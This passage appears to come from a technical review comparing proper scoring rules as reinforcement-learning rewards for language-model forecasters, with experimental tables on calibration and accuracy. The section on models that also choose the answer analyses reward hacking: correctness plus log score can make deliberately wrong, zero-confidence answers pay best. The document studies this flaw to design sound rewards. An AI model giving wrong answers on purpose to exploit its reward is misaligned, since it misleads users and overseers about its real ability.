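| Beta(2,8) | 8.9 | 12.2 | 6.3 | 1 | 0.00002 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.00001 | 0.0008 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.0008 |

All five are strictly proper, yet Beta(8,8) barely distinguishes a report of 5% from one of 10%.

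The weight doesn't make any single question more informative, because it scales the average advantage of the better report and the noise around that advantage equally. If two rollouts give probabilities that differ by a small amount h, their penalties differ by about h(1 − p)w(p) after a yes and hp·w(p) after a no, and both differences are proportional to w(p). The advantage of reporting 31% instead of 30% equals one standard error after about 8,600 outcomes under the Brier score and about 8,500 under the log score.

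The choice of score changes how much each question contributes to a batch. Suppose two rollouts gave probabilities of 1% and 2% to an event that then happened. Their log penalties differ by 0.69, which is 35 times the difference between reports of 50% and 51%. Under the Brier score, the ratio is 2. In a batch of 32 questions, one such surprise can therefore outweigh the other 31 under the log score. The log score thus makes updates vary more from batch to batch, which fits Mantic's experience that training was more stable with the Brier score.

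A bounded score such as Brier limits how much one unexpected outcome can affect training, while the log penalty can still be large after clipping. The scores also differ in scale, and multiplying a reward by a constant greater than 1 doesn't change the best report but acts like a higher learning rate unless the optimizer rescales its updates.

### Five scores on the same yes-or-no questions

Turtel and colleagues tested these differences by training five copies of GPT-OSS-120B on the same 7,076 questions, with the same number of steps and rollouts, and changing only the score. The 965 test questions covered politics, economics, business, science and sports. The ranking column in the table gives the chance that a model assigned a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that didn't.

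| Reward | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | Ranking | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | **0.513** | **0.043** | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | **0.1648** | 0.519 | 0.057 | **0.751** | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| Untrained | 0.1861 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

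Training with each reward improved on the untrained model. The log and Brier rewards gave nearly the same accuracy, with Brier scores 0.0005 apart, but differed more in calibration. The Beta(8,8) reward did worst on both accuracy and calibration. Its weighting may explain this, since training moved many forecasts toward low probabilities, where Beta(8,8) hardly penalizes errors.

The differences in length are harder to explain. The Beta(8,8) model wrote about seven times as much as the spherical one, so the runs used different amounts of compute. Turtel and colleagues also used one learning rate for all five rewards instead of tuning it for each.

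The table has only one training run per reward. For the log and Brier rewards, the researchers also compared three random seeds.

| | Log reward, three seeds | Mean | Brier reward, three seeds | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.1638, 0.1644, 0.1670 | 0.1651 | 0.1682, 0.1669, 0.1635 | 0.1662 |
| Calibration error | 0.034, 0.031, 0.063 | 0.043 | 0.073, 0.059, 0.065 | 0.066 |

The log-trained models now had the slightly better Brier score, so which reward gives better accuracy depends on the seed. The average ranking measure was 0.7395 for both. The log-trained models were again better calibrated on average, but the gap was only about two standard errors, and the worst log run was less well calibrated than the best Brier run.

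The earlier experiment by Gan and colleagues had the opposite result: a reward based on the Brier score produced better calibration than one based on the log score. The two experiments used different questions and training methods, but together they give little reason to expect either score to produce better calibration in general.

Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model that divides forecasting error into bias, noise and missing information. They estimated that the Brier-trained models drew more information from the evidence, while the log-trained models had less bias and noise. The estimated probability of these differences is above 99.9%, but it applies only to the six trained models they compared, and other training runs might give different results.

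If the pattern holds, the Brier-trained model should gain more from pooling, because pooling removes scatter. In the original runs, taking the median of five forecasts improved that model's Brier score by 0.0038, compared with 0.0026 for the log-trained model. A designer who plans to pool forecasts might therefore choose a different reward from a designer who plans to use a single response.

The training algorithm can matter more than the choice of score. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation within a group can shift the target of training, and Ye and colleagues found that it worsened both the Brier and log scores, whichever of the two was the reward.

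### GPU Forecasters

The GPU Forecasters experiment by Khan and colleagues compared two scores on forecasts of how much a rewritten program's speed would change. The forecasts used eight bins, from "at least four times slower" to "more than four times faster". Testing a rewrite on a real processor took 20 seconds on average for one type of program and about 150 for another, so good forecasts would save time by letting an automated search test only the most promising candidates.

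The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B with three rewards. The first gave 1 if the predicted bin was right and 0 otherwise. The second added 1 minus a Brier penalty to the first, and the third instead added 1 minus a ranked probability penalty, which the paper calls CRPS. The Brier penalty was half the usual sum over bins, and the ranked penalty was the usual sum divided by 7, so both ranged from 0 to 1.

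The test set had 480 programs from six tasks, spread roughly evenly over the bins. Khan and colleagues used three measures:

- *Speedup recovered* ranks the candidates by forecast speedup, takes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%, and compares the fastest program in that group with the fastest overall. The score is the average over the five cutoffs.
- *Calibration error* compares the probability given to the predicted bin with how often that bin was right.
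- *Point error* is the average gap between the measured speedup and a typical value for the predicted bin. An error of 1 means that a program forecast to run at twice the original speed ran at three times.

The table shows the untrained model's results and the changes after training.

| | Speedup recovered | Calibration error | Point error | Reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 82.88% | 0.441 | 0.643 | |
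| Correctness only | −1.29 points | −0.031 | +0.118 | −812 tokens |
| Correctness plus Brier | **+2.06 points** | **−0.106** | +0.130 | −982 tokens |
| Correctness plus CRPS | −1.05 points | −0.025 | **+0.100** | +184 tokens |

The Brier reward was the only reward that improved the ranking, and it reduced calibration error about four times as much as CRPS did. Khan and colleagues had expected CRPS to give the best ranking, because the bins are ordered and CRPS gives credit for near misses.

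Adding the Brier term also made confidence a better guide to error. On a scale where 0 means that error never rises as confidence rises and 1 means that it always does, the untrained model scored 0.22. Training on correctness alone worsened the score to 0.52, while adding the Brier term improved it to 0.05. The Brier-trained model was still very overconfident, with a calibration error of about 0.335.

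Point error rose under all three rewards. The correctness bonus may explain this, because it rewards guessing the most likely bin, while guessing the median gives the lowest average distance. If the probabilities are 40% for the lowest bin and 30% for each of the next two, the lowest bin is the most likely but the middle one is the median.

### Why incentives don't explain the gap

The correctness bonus might seem to spoil the proper score, but it doesn't. Let q be the true probabilities, p the reported ones and b the predicted bin. The expected reward for correctness plus Brier is

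q_b + 1 − (expected Brier penalty of p).

The first term is highest when b is a most likely bin. The last term is lowest only when p = q, and those probabilities also show which bins are most likely. The model can therefore get the best value of both terms by reporting p = q, and any other probabilities do worse. The same argument works for CRPS, so both sums are strictly proper and are maximized by the same probabilities.

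The scaling of the two penalties is a more likely explanation. Suppose the true probabilities over five neighboring bins are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and the model puts everything on the middle one. The regret is

Brier: ½ × (0.1² + 0.2² + 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.23

CRPS: (0.1² + 0.3² + 0.3² + 0.1²) / 7 = 0.029.

The Brier term therefore penalized this kind of overconfidence eight times as heavily, although both penalties had the same range and the correctness bonus was the same size. CRPS reaches its maximum only when a forecast is certain and wrong by seven bins, and most real errors are much smaller. The CRPS run resembled the correctness-only run on all three measures, which fits this explanation. Dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation wouldn't remove the imbalance, because it rescales the bonus and the penalty together.

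Ranking by expected speedup may also have disadvantaged CRPS. Expected speedup depends most on the upper bins, where typical speedups are far apart. The typical speedup rises by 0.24 from the second bin to the third, but by 1.15 from the sixth to the seventh. CRPS gave every boundary between bins the same weight. Weighting each boundary by the gap in speedup would keep the score strictly proper and match the ranking measure more closely.

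The experiment was also small. Each reward had one training run of 20 steps, with eight program comparisons per step and eight rollouts per comparison. Each run therefore had 1,280 rollouts, compared with 51,200 in the experiments by Turtel and colleagues. The untrained model's speedup recovered had a standard deviation of 3.85 points across three rounds of sampling, so a gain of 2.06 points could easily be chance. The drop of 0.106 in calibration error is much larger than the sampling variation of 0.011, but another training run might have given a different drop.

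Khan and colleagues then used the Brier-trained model in real searches. One search measured every candidate, while the other generated four times as many and measured the quarter that the model ranked highest. With the same number of measurements, the model-guided search found a faster program on three tasks, roughly tied on one, and was 5% and 7% behind on the other two. This suggests the forecasts are useful, but Khan and colleagues didn't run the same searches with the CRPS-trained or untrained model.

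### When the model also chooses the answer

In GPU Forecasters, the model's choice of bin doesn't affect how fast the program runs, so the unavoidable part of the penalty is fixed, and the sum would also have been strictly proper with a log penalty instead of the Brier one. But when the score applies to the event "my answer is right", the model can make that event more or less predictable by choosing a different answer.

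Damani and colleagues work out which scores are safe in this case. Suppose an answer has a chance π of being right, the model reports π honestly, and a right answer earns a bonus of λ. The expected reward is

λπ − πS(π, 1) − (1 − π)S(π, 0).

For a proper score, the slope of this expression in π is

λ − [S(π, 1) − S(π, 0)].

If this slope is never negative, a more likely answer never has a lower expected reward. For the Brier score, the bracket is (1 − π)² − π² = 1 − 2π, which is at most 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough and makes the expected reward π². For the log score, the bracket is ln((1 − π)/π), which grows without limit as π approaches zero. With a bonus of 1, the expected reward falls as π rises from 0 to 27% and increases only after that.

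| Chance that the answer is right | Correctness plus Brier | Correctness plus log |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.003 | −0.149 |
| 30% | 0.090 | −0.311 |
| 50% | 0.250 | −0.193 |
| 65% | 0.423 | 0.003 |
| 90% | 0.810 | 0.575 |

If the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right and another has a 5% chance, correctness plus the log score favors the 5% answer. An answer known to be wrong scores higher on average than either, as in the earlier example, and is the best choice unless the model has an answer that is at least 65% likely to be right.

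A larger bonus alone shrinks the problem without removing it. With λ = 5, the reward still falls as π rises to 0.7%. If the designer also clips confidence to between 0.001 and 0.999, the bracket can't exceed 6.91, so a bonus of 7 is enough to remove the problem.

The analysis of Multi-Answer RL showed that even the Brier score has this weakness without a bonus. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods rewarding only calibration could teach models to give wrong answers on purpose, with zero confidence.

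### What changes for numeric forecasts

Scores also weight questions differently for richer forecasts. The log score gives more weight to unlikely outcomes, and an unscaled CRPS gives more weight to quantities with large uncertainties. Numeric scores also differ in how much a model can learn from each question. Suppose the outcome is drawn from a normal distribution, and the model reports a normal distribution whose mean or standard deviation is slightly wrong. For each score, the average slope of the penalty points toward the right value, but the slope varies randomly between outcomes. Comparing the average with this variation gives the number of questions needed, relative to the log score, to detect the error equally reliably.

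| Score | Error in the mean | Error in the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CRPS | 1.05 | 1.24 |
| Quantile scores at 5%, 50% and 95% | 1.23 | 1.56 |

The CRPS is almost as efficient as the log score for correcting the mean, but it needs 24% more questions to correct the spread, and scoring three quantiles needs 56% more. This modestly favors the log score for a model that starts out overconfident.

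The log score needs fewer questions than the CRPS to correct the mean when outcomes are well behaved, but a few surprises or misrecorded results are enough to reverse this. The slope of the log penalty in the mean is (μ − y)/σ², which grows with the size of the miss, while the slope of the CRPS is 1 − 2Φ((y − μ)/σ), which always lies between −1 and 1. If 1% of outcomes come from a curve five times as wide and the model keeps reporting the narrow curve, the log score needs about 15% more questions than the CRPS to correct the mean.

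Experiments with numeric rewards don't settle which effect matters more. Park and colleagues compared squared error, which isn't a strictly proper score for distributions, with their reward for groups of samples. Li and colleagues' token-based weather model allows a partial comparison, because they tuned it on the fair CRPS after ordinary token training. About four-fifths of the improvement at five days came from tuning on one-day forecasts alone, and the error of the average forecast also fell. But the tuned model had more training than the original, and they didn't test a version with the same amount of extra training on the log score.

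### The missing test

No published experiment appears to have trained the same language model on the log score, the CRPS and quantile scores in turn, using the same numeric questions. Such a test would need a forecast format that works with all three scores, such as a mixture of probability distributions from which a program can calculate the density and the quantiles. Each quantity would also need a scale fixed before the forecast.

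The researchers would also have to tune the learning rate separately for each reward, set the same limit on total tokens for each, and judge every model on all three scores, coverage, and rare extreme results. If they added a correctness bonus, they would need to vary its size, since a fixed bonus could recreate the imbalance in GPU Forecasters.

Detecting small differences between rewards would take many more runs than previous studies used. Turtel and colleagues found a difference of 0.0011 in Brier score between the log and Brier rewards, and their three-seed results imply a standard deviation of about 0.002 between runs. With that much variation, each reward would need about 30 runs for a difference of 0.0011 to equal two standard errors. Larger differences, such as the one in calibration, would take far fewer.

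A useful control would correct each model's forecasts after training, using a separate set of resolved questions. Damani and colleagues trained a second network to predict whether answers were right. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.07, compared with 0.03 for the Brier reward, and on mathematics problems both had an error of 0.10. If a simple correction of this kind removed most of the differences between rewards, a designer could choose the score that trains most reliably and fix the calibration later.
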